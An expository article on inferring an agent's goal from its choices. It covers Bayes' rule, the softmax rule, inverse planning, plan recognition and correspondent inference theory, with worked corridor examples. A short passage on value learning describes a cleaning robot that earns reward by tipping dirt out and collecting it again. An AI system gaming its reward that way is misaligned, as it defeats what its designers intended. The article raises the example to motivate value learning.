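# Inferring an agent's goal from its choice when the alternatives would have led to the same outcome

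## Choices, alternatives and what an observer can learn from them

Goal inference means working out from a person's actions what they are trying to bring about. An observer does this by comparing what the person did with what they could have done instead. If every available action would have led to the same outcome, the choice is almost no evidence that the person wanted that outcome.

A guest leaves a sitting room by the left of two equally long corridors. She wants either tea, which is in the kitchen, or a book, which is in the library, and an observer wants to know which. The guest and the observer know where the corridors lead. In the first case, both corridors lead to the kitchen. In the second, the left one leads to the kitchen and the right one to the library. Her walk would look the same in both cases, but in the second her left turn is good evidence that she wants tea. It is no evidence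 in the first, because turning right would also have taken her to the kitchen.

The guest is the *agent*, who makes the choice. The *observer* sees the choice and infers the goal from it. The *choice set* is every action available to the agent at the moment of choice, including doing nothing where that is possible, and an *alternative* is any action in the choice set that the agent did not take. Staying in the chair was one of the guest's alternatives. In the first version, no corridor leads to the library, so a guest who wanted a book had no reason to get up. Her getting up is therefore some evidence that she wanted tea, but her turning left rather than right is not.

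An *outcome* is the state of the world that an action brings about, and the observer has to decide how finely to describe it before asking whether two actions have the same one. The two corridors in the first version have the same outcome if it is described as which room she ends up in, but they may have different outcomes if it is described as which paintings she passes on the way. An observer who suspects she wants to look at the paintings should use the finer description.

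### Goals and preferences

A *goal* is an outcome the agent is trying to bring about. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from almost the same definition, in which a goal is a particular state of the environment that the agent pursues. They think this is too rigid to cover everything people attribute to each other, so they add goals that change along the way and goals with subgoals. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that determines which one the agent would choose if several were available. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, minus the effort or other drawbacks of the action when those are counted. A guest may like tea and still stay in her chair because she dislikes the walk more than she values the tea.

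Goals and preferences are different, though treating them as the same is often harmless. A person can have a goal without having any alternative to compare it with. If there is only tea in the house, a guest can set out to get tea, even though she might have chosen coffee if there had been some. She may also like books better than tea in general and still have the goal of getting tea this afternoon. Baker and colleagues similarly describe preferences as lasting features of a person that apply across situations, and goals as arising from each new situation.

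Researchers disagree about how much an observer can predict from an agent's goal without knowing the agent's preference. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, describe this dispute in research on infants. In several experiments, infants watched an agent repeatedly approach an object that stood alone. When a second object appeared beside it, the infants showed no sign of expecting the agent to keep choosing the first. The commonly accepted explanation was that the infants had seen a goal but no preference. On this account, the agent might not have chosen the first object if the second had been there from the start, so the infants could not use the earlier goal to predict the new choice.

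Hernik and Southgate think this explanation makes goals nearly useless. Someone chasing a man down an empty street will presumably keep chasing him when he runs into a crowd, and an observer can predict this without knowing how the pursuer ranks him against each passer-by. That seems right, but only because an agent who has taken up a goal tends to keep it for a while, which lets the observer predict the next few moves. This persistence gives the observer no grounds for saying that the agent would have picked the same outcome if more options had been available. A *constrained choice*, one made when only one option or one kind of outcome was available, can be decent evidence of a goal (if the agent went to some trouble over it, for example) without showing how the agent ranks that outcome against others.

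### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

The standard tool for deciding how far a piece of evidence should move an observer is Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and ends with a *posterior*, its probability afterwards. With two rival hypotheses the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

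The left side is the posterior odds of hypothesis $H_1$ against $H_2$, given the evidence $E$. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is true.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a disease that affects 0.5 per cent of people. The test is positive for 99 per cent of those who have the disease and 2 per cent of those who do not. The prior odds of illness are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 divided by 0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, a probability of roughly 20 per cent. The positive result is strong evidence of illness, raising the odds almost fiftyfold, but the patient is still probably healthy.

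Now suppose a faulty batch of the test still comes out positive for 99 per cent of sick people, but also for 99 per cent of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 divided by 0.99, which is 1, so a positive result leaves the odds of illness at 1 to 199. Repeating the test doesn't help, because even a hundred positives from the faulty batch would leave the odds unchanged. A second independent positive from the good batch, by comparison, multiplies the odds by another 49.5 and brings them to about 12 to 1 in favour of illness.

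In the first version of the corridor story, the left turn is like a positive result from the faulty batch. Let $H_1$ be that the guest wants tea, $H_2$ that she wants a book, and $E$ that, once up, she turns left. Left and right serve her equally well if she wants tea and equally badly if she wants a book, so the probability of a left turn is the same under both hypotheses. That probability need not be one half. A guest with a habit of keeping left would turn left almost every time, but she would do so whatever she wanted, so the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

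A ratio of 1 is also no evidence against tea, and it leaves the observer's prior unchanged. If the guest has had tea at four o'clock every day this week and it is now four o'clock, the observer should go on expecting tea in both versions, though in the first version the left turn adds nothing to that expectation.

In the second version a guest who wants tea is more likely to turn left than a guest who wants a book, so the ratio is above 1. How far above depends on how reliably she takes the corridor that suits her, and the observer cannot read that off a single walk. The observer needs a *choice rule*, a model of how utilities produce choices. (Much of the work on this subject uses the softmax rule, which makes better options more probable without making them certain.)

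There is some evidence that people consider the paths an agent did not take. Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. Goal A was in the upper right corner, goal B was in the lower right, and the position of the third varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge between the dot and the two corners. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid and the dot went round the top of it, people rated A and B about equally likely until the dot had cleared the wall, because the way round was close to the shortest path to either. When the wall had a gap in the middle and the dot took the same way round, they rated B markedly lower while the dot was still on its way, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap.

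The dot moved identically in the two conditions up to that moment, and the experimenters changed only a route that it did not take. The study was small and its stimuli were very simple. Because the cover story told participants that each dot was an alien on its way to a goal, the study bears on how people decide *which* goal an agent has, and much less on how they decide whether it has one at all.

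### Where the idea comes from

The study of how people explain each other's actions goes back largely to the psychologist Fritz Heider. According to Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, his book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) set out the everyday concepts people use in these explanations, such as "want", "can" and "intend", and treated the distinction between intentional and unintentional causes as central. Edward Jones and Keith Davis built on Heider's work in 1965 with correspondent inference theory, in which the observer compares the effects of the chosen action with those of the rejected alternatives. The two corridors example uses the same principle but adds arithmetic. Malle and Ickes complain that most later attribution researchers lost interest in intentions and instead asked people to rate how far a person's traits or the situation had caused some behaviour.

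Psychologists developed mathematical models of this inference in the 2000s. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed the name *inverse planning*, by analogy with the description of vision as inverse graphics. A planner works forward from goals and beliefs to actions, while an observer assumes that the agent plans roughly rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals and beliefs behind its actions. Computer scientists had already posed a closely related problem. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of computing a reward function (an assignment of value to states or actions) that would explain observed behaviour in a known environment. He and Andrew Ng followed it up with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. The psychologists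 acknowledged the similarity, but their main reservation was that the goals people attribute to one another have much more structure than the reward functions in conventional inverse reinforcement learning.

### Why it matters for value learning

In value learning, a machine tries to infer what people value from how they behave. The practical motive, according to Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey of inverse reinforcement learning, is to avoid specifying the reward function by hand. Hand-written reward functions easily go wrong. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each load of dirt it picks up, its best policy is to tip the dirt out and pick it up again. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a system trained on a reward function does not account for anything its designers forgot to include, and that there are far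 more things it should not do than things it should.

Learning from behaviour avoids the list, but the observed choices may not reveal the goal, as with the guest's corridors. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell identified as a key issue that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed behaviour, even when the behaviour is optimal and the learner knows all of it. This can happen when the people observed had no alternatives that would have distinguished between the candidate reward functions. Suppose a system learns from ten thousand recorded walks in a house where both corridors lead to the kitchen, and concludes that guests there prefer tea to books. It will predict every further walk correctly as long as the layout stays the same, so nobody checking its predictions will have reason to correct it. If somebody later adds a door to the library, the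 system will still fetch tea for guests who would rather have a book.

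## How inverse planning turns a choice into evidence about a goal

To measure how strongly the guest's left turn supports a particular goal, an observer has to work out how probable the turn was under each goal she might have had. Inverse planning does this by solving her planning problem once for each goal and comparing each solution with what she did.

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior over them, say tea or a book at even odds, and predicts the outcome of each action in the choice set. An action's utility under a given goal is the value of its outcome to a guest with that goal, minus the action's drawbacks, such as effort. A choice rule turns the utilities of all the actions into probabilities. The probability of the action the guest actually took is the *likelihood* of that goal, and Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the prior.

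In symbols, let $o(a)$ be the outcome of action $a$, $c(a)$ its cost, and $v_g$ the value of an outcome to someone with goal $g$. Then

$$u_g(a) = v_g(o(a)) - c(a), \qquad P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The alternatives affect the inference through $P(a \mid g)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ if her goal is $g$. This probability depends on what else she could have done, so the observer cannot compute the likelihood of a left turn without knowing what was down the right-hand corridor.

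### The softmax rule

The usual choice rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta u_g(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta u_g(b)}}$$

Here $b$ runs over the whole choice set and $\beta$ is the consistency parameter. At $\beta = 0$ every exponential equals 1, so the agent chooses uniformly at random. As $\beta$ grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to take the best action. If one action's utility is higher than another's by $d$, the agent is $e^{\beta d}$ times as likely to take it. Adding the same amount to every utility therefore doesn't change the probabilities.

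According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), the formula has three independent precedents: an axiom about choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, a 1974 derivation by the economist Daniel McFadden, and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics. Luce's axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that the relative probability of two actions not depend on which other actions are available.

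Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that few further assumptions are needed to get the exponential. Suppose the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference $d$ between their utilities, through some function $\psi(d)$. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. So $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$, and if better actions are always more probable, only an exponential fits. Pitis offers this as a reason to design agents that way and does not claim that people choose like this. He also warns that the axiom fails when actions are similar or redundant. This warning will matter for the guest, because two corridors to the same kitchen are highly redundant.

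### When every action leads to the same outcome

Suppose the agent has $n$ actions and all of them lead to the same outcome $o$ at the same cost $c$. Under goal $g$, every action then has the same utility, $v_g(o) - c$. Call it $k_g$. The softmax rule gives

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta k_g}}{n\,e^{\beta k_g}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The number $k_g$ may well differ from goal to goal, since a guest who wants tea is happier to end up in the kitchen than a guest who wants a book. It cancels all the same, so the action has probability $1/n$ under every goal. Putting this into Bayes' rule,

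$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} \tfrac{1}{n}\,P(g')} = P(g)$$

because the priors add up to 1. The posterior equals the prior, whatever the prior was, however many goals the observer is considering, and however consistent the agent is.

We learn no more about the goal from a perfectly rational agent than from one who follows the noisy softmax rule. A perfectly rational agent never takes a worse action, but here all the actions are equally good, so she has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by tossing a coin or always going left. Let $t(a)$ be the probability that she breaks the tie in favour of $a$. If her goal doesn't affect how she breaks the tie, then $P(a \mid g) = t(a)$ for every $g$, and $t(a)$ cancels just as $1/n$ did.

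*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes random-utility models, another way to model imperfect choice. In these models, the agent adds a random disturbance to each action's utility and takes the action with the highest total. If the disturbances follow the same distribution for every action, $n$ equally good actions again have probability $1/n$ each.

The result fails if the way she breaks ties depends on her goal. Suppose guests who want tea turn left 70 per cent of the time, and guests who want a book 40 per cent, even though both corridors end in the kitchen. A left turn then favours tea by 1.75 to 1. But an observer could learn this only by watching guests whose goals were known, not from the layout of the house or the assumption that she plans sensibly.

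### The corridors in numbers

In this example, the room the guest wants is worth 3 to her and the other room is worth 0. Walking down either corridor reduces her utility by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Before seeing her choice, the observer thinks she is equally likely to want tea or a book.

In the house where both corridors lead to the kitchen, suppose for now that she has to leave the sitting room. If she wants tea, each corridor has utility $3 - 1 = 2$. If she wants a book, each has utility $0 - 1 = -1$. She turns left with probability one half under either goal, so the posterior for tea stays at 0.50.

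Now suppose the left corridor leads to the kitchen and the right one to the library. If she wants tea, left has utility 2 and right has $-1$, so she turns left with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^{-1})$, or 0.953. If she wants a book, the utilities swap and the probability of a left turn is 0.047. A left turn is therefore $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely if she wants tea as if she wants a book, and the posterior for tea is 0.953. A more consistent guest would give stronger evidence. With $\beta$ at 2, the same left turn would favour tea by about 400 to 1.

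Finally, suppose both corridors lead to the kitchen again, but she can also stay in her chair, which takes no effort, gets her nothing and so has utility 0. She turns left with probability $e^2/(2e^2 + 1)$, or 0.468, if she wants tea, and $e^{-1}/(2e^{-1} + 1)$, or 0.212, if she wants a book.

| Where the corridors lead | Left turn if she wants tea | Left turn if she wants a book | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for tea |
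|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the kitchen, and she has to walk | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Left to the kitchen, right to the library | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20.1 | 0.953 |
| Both to the kitchen, and she may stay seated | 0.468 | 0.212 | 2.2 | 0.69 |

The probability that she wants tea rises from 0.50 to 0.69 entirely because she got up. She gets up with probability 0.937 if she wants tea and 0.424 if she wants a book, a ratio of 2.2. Once she is up, she turns left half the time under either goal, so an observer who heard her leave without seeing which way she went would reach the same 0.69.

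That figure also depends on how tiresome she finds sitting still. If it were as tiresome as walking, she would have less reason to stay put when she wanted a book, and the posterior would be only 0.59.

Pitis's warning about redundant actions applies here too. The softmax rule counts the two corridors as separate actions, so each one makes getting up more likely. With ten identical corridors to the kitchen, a guest who wanted a book would get up 79 per cent of the time, and seeing her get up would raise the probability that she wants tea to only 0.56. This is absurd, because having more ways to reach a room she doesn't want wouldn't make her more likely to get up. If the observer counts the corridors as one action, "walk to the kitchen", that probability is 0.77.

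*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how people treat near-duplicate options. Participants picked a path round an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right, both very similar to the one already there. The softmax rule predicted that the share going left would drop to 23 per cent, but it was 41 per cent. A model in which similar paths share their probability predicted no drop, and the result was statistically compatible with that. The second group had only 37 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but participants clearly did not treat the three similar paths as three separate options. For the guest, 0.77 is therefore probably more accurate than 0.69. Alternatives that share only some of their attributes need a more detailed treatment. Whichever way the options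 are counted, choosing left over right gives no evidence about the goal.

### How much one choice can show

So far the rival to tea has been a book. An observer may also wonder whether the guest is trying to get anything at all. Take as the rival an agent who does not care about outcomes or costs and picks each of the $n$ actions with probability $1/n$. The likelihood ratio in favour of goal $g$ is then

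$$\frac{P(a \mid g)}{1/n} = n\,P(a \mid g) \le n$$

because no probability exceeds 1. A single choice from $n$ options can multiply the odds of a goal, against not caring, by at most $n$. The guest who turns left towards the kitchen and away from the library raises them by $2 \times 0.953$, or 1.9, and no amount of consistency on her part could push this above 2.

The limit is lower when other actions are as good as the one she took. If $m$ actions, including hers, have the same utility under $g$, the softmax rule gives each of them the same probability, which can be at most $1/m$. The odds then rise by a factor of at most $n/m$. For the guest who could have stayed in her chair or taken either of two corridors to the kitchen, the limit is 3/2 and the actual factor is 1.4. When all the actions are equally good, $m$ equals $n$ and the factor is exactly 1, which is the earlier result.

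There is no such limit when the rival hypothesis is another goal. The left turn favoured tea over a book by 20 to 1, even with only two options, because someone who wants a book avoids the kitchen corridor, while someone who doesn't care takes it half the time. The limit also doesn't apply when the rival hypothesis is that the guest is indifferent between the rooms but dislikes walking. Unlike a guest who picks at random, she would tend to stay seated, so there is no limit to how strongly getting up can count against that hypothesis.

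MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, reach the same limit using a different method. They fit a softmax model of a given goal to a system's behaviour, using the value of $\beta$ that fits best, and measure how strongly the system pursues that goal by how much better the model predicts its behaviour than random choice does. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

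In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds per choice. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, or a factor of about 1.2. They prove that the score can never exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. They also prove that it is zero whenever the decisions cannot affect the utility in question, so a mouse that gets cheese whichever way it runs scores zero for cheese-seeking.

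An observer may start at even odds and want to reach odds of 99 to 1 that an agent has a particular goal rather than choosing at random. Under the limit, this takes at least seven two-way choices, since six can multiply the odds by at most 64. Two choices among ten different outcomes could be enough.

### Three ways the evidence can vanish

A likelihood ratio of 1 between tea and a book can arise for different reasons, and an observer who wants better evidence needs to know which reason applies.

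*Only one action was available.* If a fire alarm empties a sitting room with one exit, the guest leaves by that exit with probability 1 whether she wants tea, a book or nothing at all. An observer can learn about her goal only if she has another action available.

If all the available actions have the same outcome, an agent's choice between them is not evidence about which outcome she wanted. Suppose she cannot stay seated and both corridors in the house lead to the kitchen. She goes left and could have gone right, but a third corridor to the kitchen would give her more options without making her choice any more informative. To infer her goal, the observer needs her to have an available action that leads somewhere else.

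*The same action was best for every candidate goal.* Suppose the left corridor leads to a hall with doors to both the kitchen and the library, and the right one leads to the garden. The alternatives now have very different outcomes. But a guest who wants tea and a guest who wants a book both turn left with probability 0.953, so the observer cannot tell from the turn which of the two a guest wants. The turn does favour tea over fresh air by 20 to 1, and over not caring by 1.9 to 1. Here the observer can wait to see which door the guest opens in the hall.

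Lumping these together leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who notices that the guest had plenty of options may conclude that her choice must be informative, which is wrong if they all lead to the kitchen. And someone who notices that the left turn did not separate tea from a book may write it off as meaningless, when it has just ruled out the garden. (In all three cases the relevant options are the ones the guest thinks she has. If she mistakenly believes that the right corridor leads to the library, her left turn is informative after all.)

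### From single choices to sequences

Most behaviour is a sequence of steps, and the observer handles it by multiplying. If the agent keeps the same goal $g$ throughout, and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, then

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The utility of each step must now include what it leads to later. A guest who wants a book benefits from turning left into the hall only because the library door is there. Computing these longer-range values is the planning part of inverse planning, and it is most of the work.

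The likelihood ratios of successive steps multiply too. Between tea and a book, the left turn into the hall has a ratio of 1, and the kitchen door has a ratio of about 20 in favour of tea. Weak evidence can also build up. Ten steps that each favour tea by 1.2 to 1 together favour it by about 6 to 1, but steps with a ratio of 1 add no evidence, however many there are.

Baker and colleagues built their model for the maze experiments on this product. At each step, the moving dot could stay put or move in any of the eight compass directions that a wall did not block. A move up, down or sideways cost 1, and a diagonal move cost $\sqrt{2}$, in proportion to its length. Staying put also cost 1, to represent a desire for steady progress. Costs stopped when the dot reached its goal, so a rational dot would take the shortest path.

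That last choice suits an agent who certainly has somewhere to go. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used nearly the same method to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. A helper's reward included the expected reward of the other agent, while a hinderer's reward counted it negatively. The model subtracted 1 from an agent's reward for a move but only 0.1 for staying put. Because the penalty for staying put was so small, an agent who moved must have had some reason to, like the guest who leaves her chair. The model's predictions correlated with the judgements of 20 adults at 0.83, against 0.77 for a model based on visual cues such as distance and changes in distance.

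### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues compared four models to find out whether people's judgements follow this calculation in detail, and what kinds of goal people have in mind when they make them. In the simplest model, the dot has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal has a small probability of changing after each step. In the third, the dot can have one subgoal on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb based only on the most recent move, so the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards.

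In the first experiment, which used the solid wall and the wall with a gap, the sixteen participants rated 99 animations. In the second, another sixteen saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched a dot make one or more complete trips to a single visible goal, sometimes with a detour, and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The figures below are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

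| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb, which uses only the dot's latest move, correlates with people's ratings almost as well as the best inverse planning model does (0.96 against 0.97). On most paths the dot heads fairly directly for its goal, so its latest move points to the same goal as its whole path. The few trials where the rule and the model should differ are therefore better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations, and Baker and colleagues looked closely at them. When the dot had gone round the wall with the gap, its latest move fitted goals A and B equally well, and the only evidence against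 B was that the dot had not gone through the gap several steps earlier. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as a model that multiplies probabilities over the whole path predicts, while the latest-move rule rated them about equal.

The third experiment shows how the alternatives affect inferences about more complicated goals. Any wiggle in a path could be a deliberate visit to an invisible subgoal. People inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was long compared with the direct route, and when trips from different starting points passed through the same spot. The model explains both results. If the dot had no subgoal, it passed up a better move at each step of a detour, and the observer has to attribute all of those choices to chance. People did not infer a subgoal when the dot went around an obstacle, where it had no shorter route to pass up.

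Different models best matched people's ratings in different experiments, so it might look as if the theory was chosen to fit the data. To check this, Baker and colleagues tested which model best explained the dots' movements, without using people's ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings. Participants may therefore have picked up what sort of goals the dots had and used that in their judgments. This is encouraging, but the correlations are with average ratings from one university's subject pool, and everyone can easily see the alternatives in the maze.

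In the first experiment, the one-goal model fitted best with the consistency parameter $\beta$ at 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best with $\beta$ at 2. The one-goal model can only explain a change of direction as a mistake, so it needs a lower $\beta$, which describes a more erratic agent. The fitted value therefore depends partly on how consistently the agent acts and partly on what the observer's model leaves out.

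### Recognising a plan by comparing two costs

Baker and colleagues' method needs a value for every action in every situation under every goal, which is feasible on a small grid but quickly becomes unmanageable elsewhere. Artificial intelligence researchers call the problem of inferring a goal from actions *plan recognition*. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to solve it with an ordinary planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions from a starting situation to a goal.

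Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, began by assuming a perfectly rational agent. Their method keeps only the candidate goals for which at least one optimal plan contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. In one example, an agent starts in room A of a building and could be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Both moves are part of some optimal route to I and some optimal route to K, but no optimal route to C includes both, so only I and K remain candidates.

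This only filters the goals and does not rank those that remain. It also breaks down if the agent makes a mistake, because a path that is not the cheapest way to anywhere rules out every goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fixed both problems with two costs for each goal. Let $c(G, O)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal $G$ that includes the observed actions $O$, and $c(G, \bar{O})$ the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not. The odds of seeing $O$ if the agent has goal $G$ are

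$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[\,c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})\,]}$$

This is the softmax rule for a choice between two options, complying with the observations and not complying. The second cost represents the alternatives.

Their own example shows why it is needed. An agent can move up, down or sideways, one square at a time, and its first move is up. Three possible goals lie further up the grid, one directly above the agent, one to the left and one to the right. Going up is part of a shortest route to each, so the 2009 method does not distinguish between them. But an agent heading for the left or right goal could have started with a sideways move without lengthening its route, while the same move would have added two steps for an agent heading straight up. With $\beta$ at 1, the upward move has probability 0.88 under the goal directly above and 0.50 under each of the others.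 If the priors are equal, the posterior probability is 0.47 for the goal directly above and 0.27 for each of the others.

The same calculation applies to the corridors. If both lead to a hall that opens onto the kitchen and the library, the lowest-cost plan with a left turn has the same cost as the lowest-cost plan without one. The difference is zero for both tea and a book, so the observer learns nothing about which she wants. If instead the left corridor leads to the kitchen, the right one leads to the library, and crossing over at the far end adds 3 to the cost, the differences are $-3$ for tea and $3$ for a book, and the ratio is again about 20.

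Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on several standard planning problems. In one, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. An average of six words tied for most likely when the observer saw a tenth of the agent's actions, and an average of 1.13 when it saw all of them. The true word was always among those tied. Finding exact costs took 20 minutes or more per problem. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but with a tenth of the actions it never ranked the true word among the most likely.

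The method uses an approximation that matters when alternatives are equivalent. It compares the best plan that includes the observed choice with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores any other plans that are equally good. Suppose four equally good corridors lead to the hall and the guest takes one of them. The true probability of her choice is one quarter under either goal, but the method gives one half because it counts the other three corridors as one. If the two goals are tea and a book, the error cancels and the likelihood ratio is still 1. But if the alternative is that she has no goal and picks a corridor at random, the method would double the odds that she has a goal, even though the true probability of her choice is one quarter either way.

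## How the evidence grows as the alternatives differ more

So far each of the guest's corridors has led to a single room, so two corridors have had either the same outcome or different ones. But most options combine several things, and two options can share some of them. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who picks a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie over one with a turkey sandwich and cake and one with a tuna sandwich and an apple. Her choice is some evidence that she likes aubergine, since no other box had any, but she may have put up with the sandwich to get the cookie. If all three boxes had contained aubergine sandwiches, her choice would have been no evidence about aubergine, though it could still have shown that she likes cookies.

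The sandwich and the cookie are *attributes* of the box. The observer now asks about each attribute separately, and the same choice can be informative about one but not another.

### Correspondent inference theory

Jones and Davis's 1965 theory explains when observers can infer a lasting trait from an act. As Jones and Harris (1967) restate it, an inference is correspondent to the extent that the same description fits both the behaviour and the attribute inferred from it. If someone leaves a generous tip and the observer concludes that she is a generous person, the inference is highly correspondent.

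To infer what the person wanted, the observer lists the effects of each option ("effects" is Jones and Davis's word for attributes) and crosses out those that the options share, because a shared effect cannot explain why she chose one option over another. Only the remaining effects, called *noncommon effects*, are informative.

Darren Newtson tested two versions of this principle in 1974. In the first, an observer can be more certain that someone wanted a particular effect if the chosen option has few other noncommon effects. In the second, the observer can be more certain if the rejected options have many noncommon effects, because the person gave up more.

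Newtson's participants read about two people who each had three ways to spend a Friday night: babysitting for a professor, going to the beach with fraternity brothers or filling in for a friend at the library. Both people chose babysitting. Newtson varied how many reasons there were for each option and asked which person was more ingratiating. If one of them could also study while babysitting, for example, that person had another reason to choose it and didn't need to be as eager to please the professor.

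In four of Newtson's six comparisons, only one version of the principle applied, and in a fifth both favoured the same person. In the sixth they conflicted. One person, whom Jern and colleagues call Lee, had two reasons to babysit and gave up four attractions elsewhere, while the other, Rachel, had one reason and gave up two. Rachel's choice had fewer competing explanations, but Lee had made the greater sacrifice, and the theory had no rule for weighing the two considerations. Newtson's participants thought Rachel was more ingratiating. Jern and Kemp report in *Decision factors that support preference learning* that later theorists claimed there was no logical reason for chosen effects to count for more than forgone ones.

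Medcof (1987), in *An Integration of Some Attribution Theories*, tried to make the theory more exact by defining a disposition as a difference between two probabilities. If arguments occur in 45 per cent of encounters generally and in 75 per cent of Jack Smith's, observers call him argumentative, and the gap measures how argumentative they think he is. This method compares Jack with other people and requires knowing his record. It doesn't help with a single choice by a stranger, because the observer can only compare the option she chose with the ones she turned down.

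### Adding up the attributes

Jern and colleagues call their solution *inverse decision-making*. It applies the softmax rule (with the consistency parameter at 1) and Bayes' rule as in the guest's corridors, but the observer is uncertain about the utility of each attribute, and an option's utility is the sum of its attributes' utilities. If $u$ is the full list of attribute utilities, and the person chooses option $j$, then

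$$U_j = \sum_{i \in j} u_i, \qquad P(u \mid j) \propto \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}\,P(u)$$

Jones and Davis's principle follows from this without further assumptions. If every option contains X, each exponential in the fraction contains the factor $e^{u_X}$, which cancels. The probability of the choice therefore doesn't depend on how much the person likes X.

In Jern and colleagues' worked example, the options are bags of candy, and each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser. The observer initially gives 1 a probability of 60 per cent and 2 a probability of 40 per cent, so the mean utility of X is 1.40.

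| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Mean utility of X after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

In the first row, both bags contain X, so the choice doesn't change the estimate. In the third row, someone who values X at 2 picks it over A with probability 0.64, averaged over the possible values of A, and someone who values X at 1 picks it with probability 0.41. The ratio is about 1.57, which raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.40 to 0.51. Adding a third bag that contains only B lowers both probabilities, to 0.46 and 0.25, because the person has another option. The second probability falls by a larger proportion, so the ratio rises to 1.88.

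An attribute of the chosen option that only some of the rejected options share gives intermediate evidence about the goal. Suppose someone picks a bag containing A and X over two others, one with B and X and one with C and D. X cannot explain why she rejected the bag with B and X, but it may explain why she rejected the one with C and D. The 1965 theory sorted effects into common and noncommon, whereas this model gives partly shared effects intermediate weight.

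### Forty-seven choices in order

In their first experiment, Jern and colleagues gave 85 Carnegie Mellon University students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed one to five options and marked the one somebody had chosen, which always contained the attribute X. The cards covered every distinct arrangement of up to five attributes that met a few restrictions, such as having no duplicate options. The attributes were candies for 43 students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the other 42. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for the shocks, found it tolerable.

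For the candies, the model's predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For the shocks it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on which measure of liking the model used. Jern and colleagues assumed in advance that each candy had a utility of 4, give or take 2, rather than tuning the model to these judgements. They found that other reasonable values made little difference.

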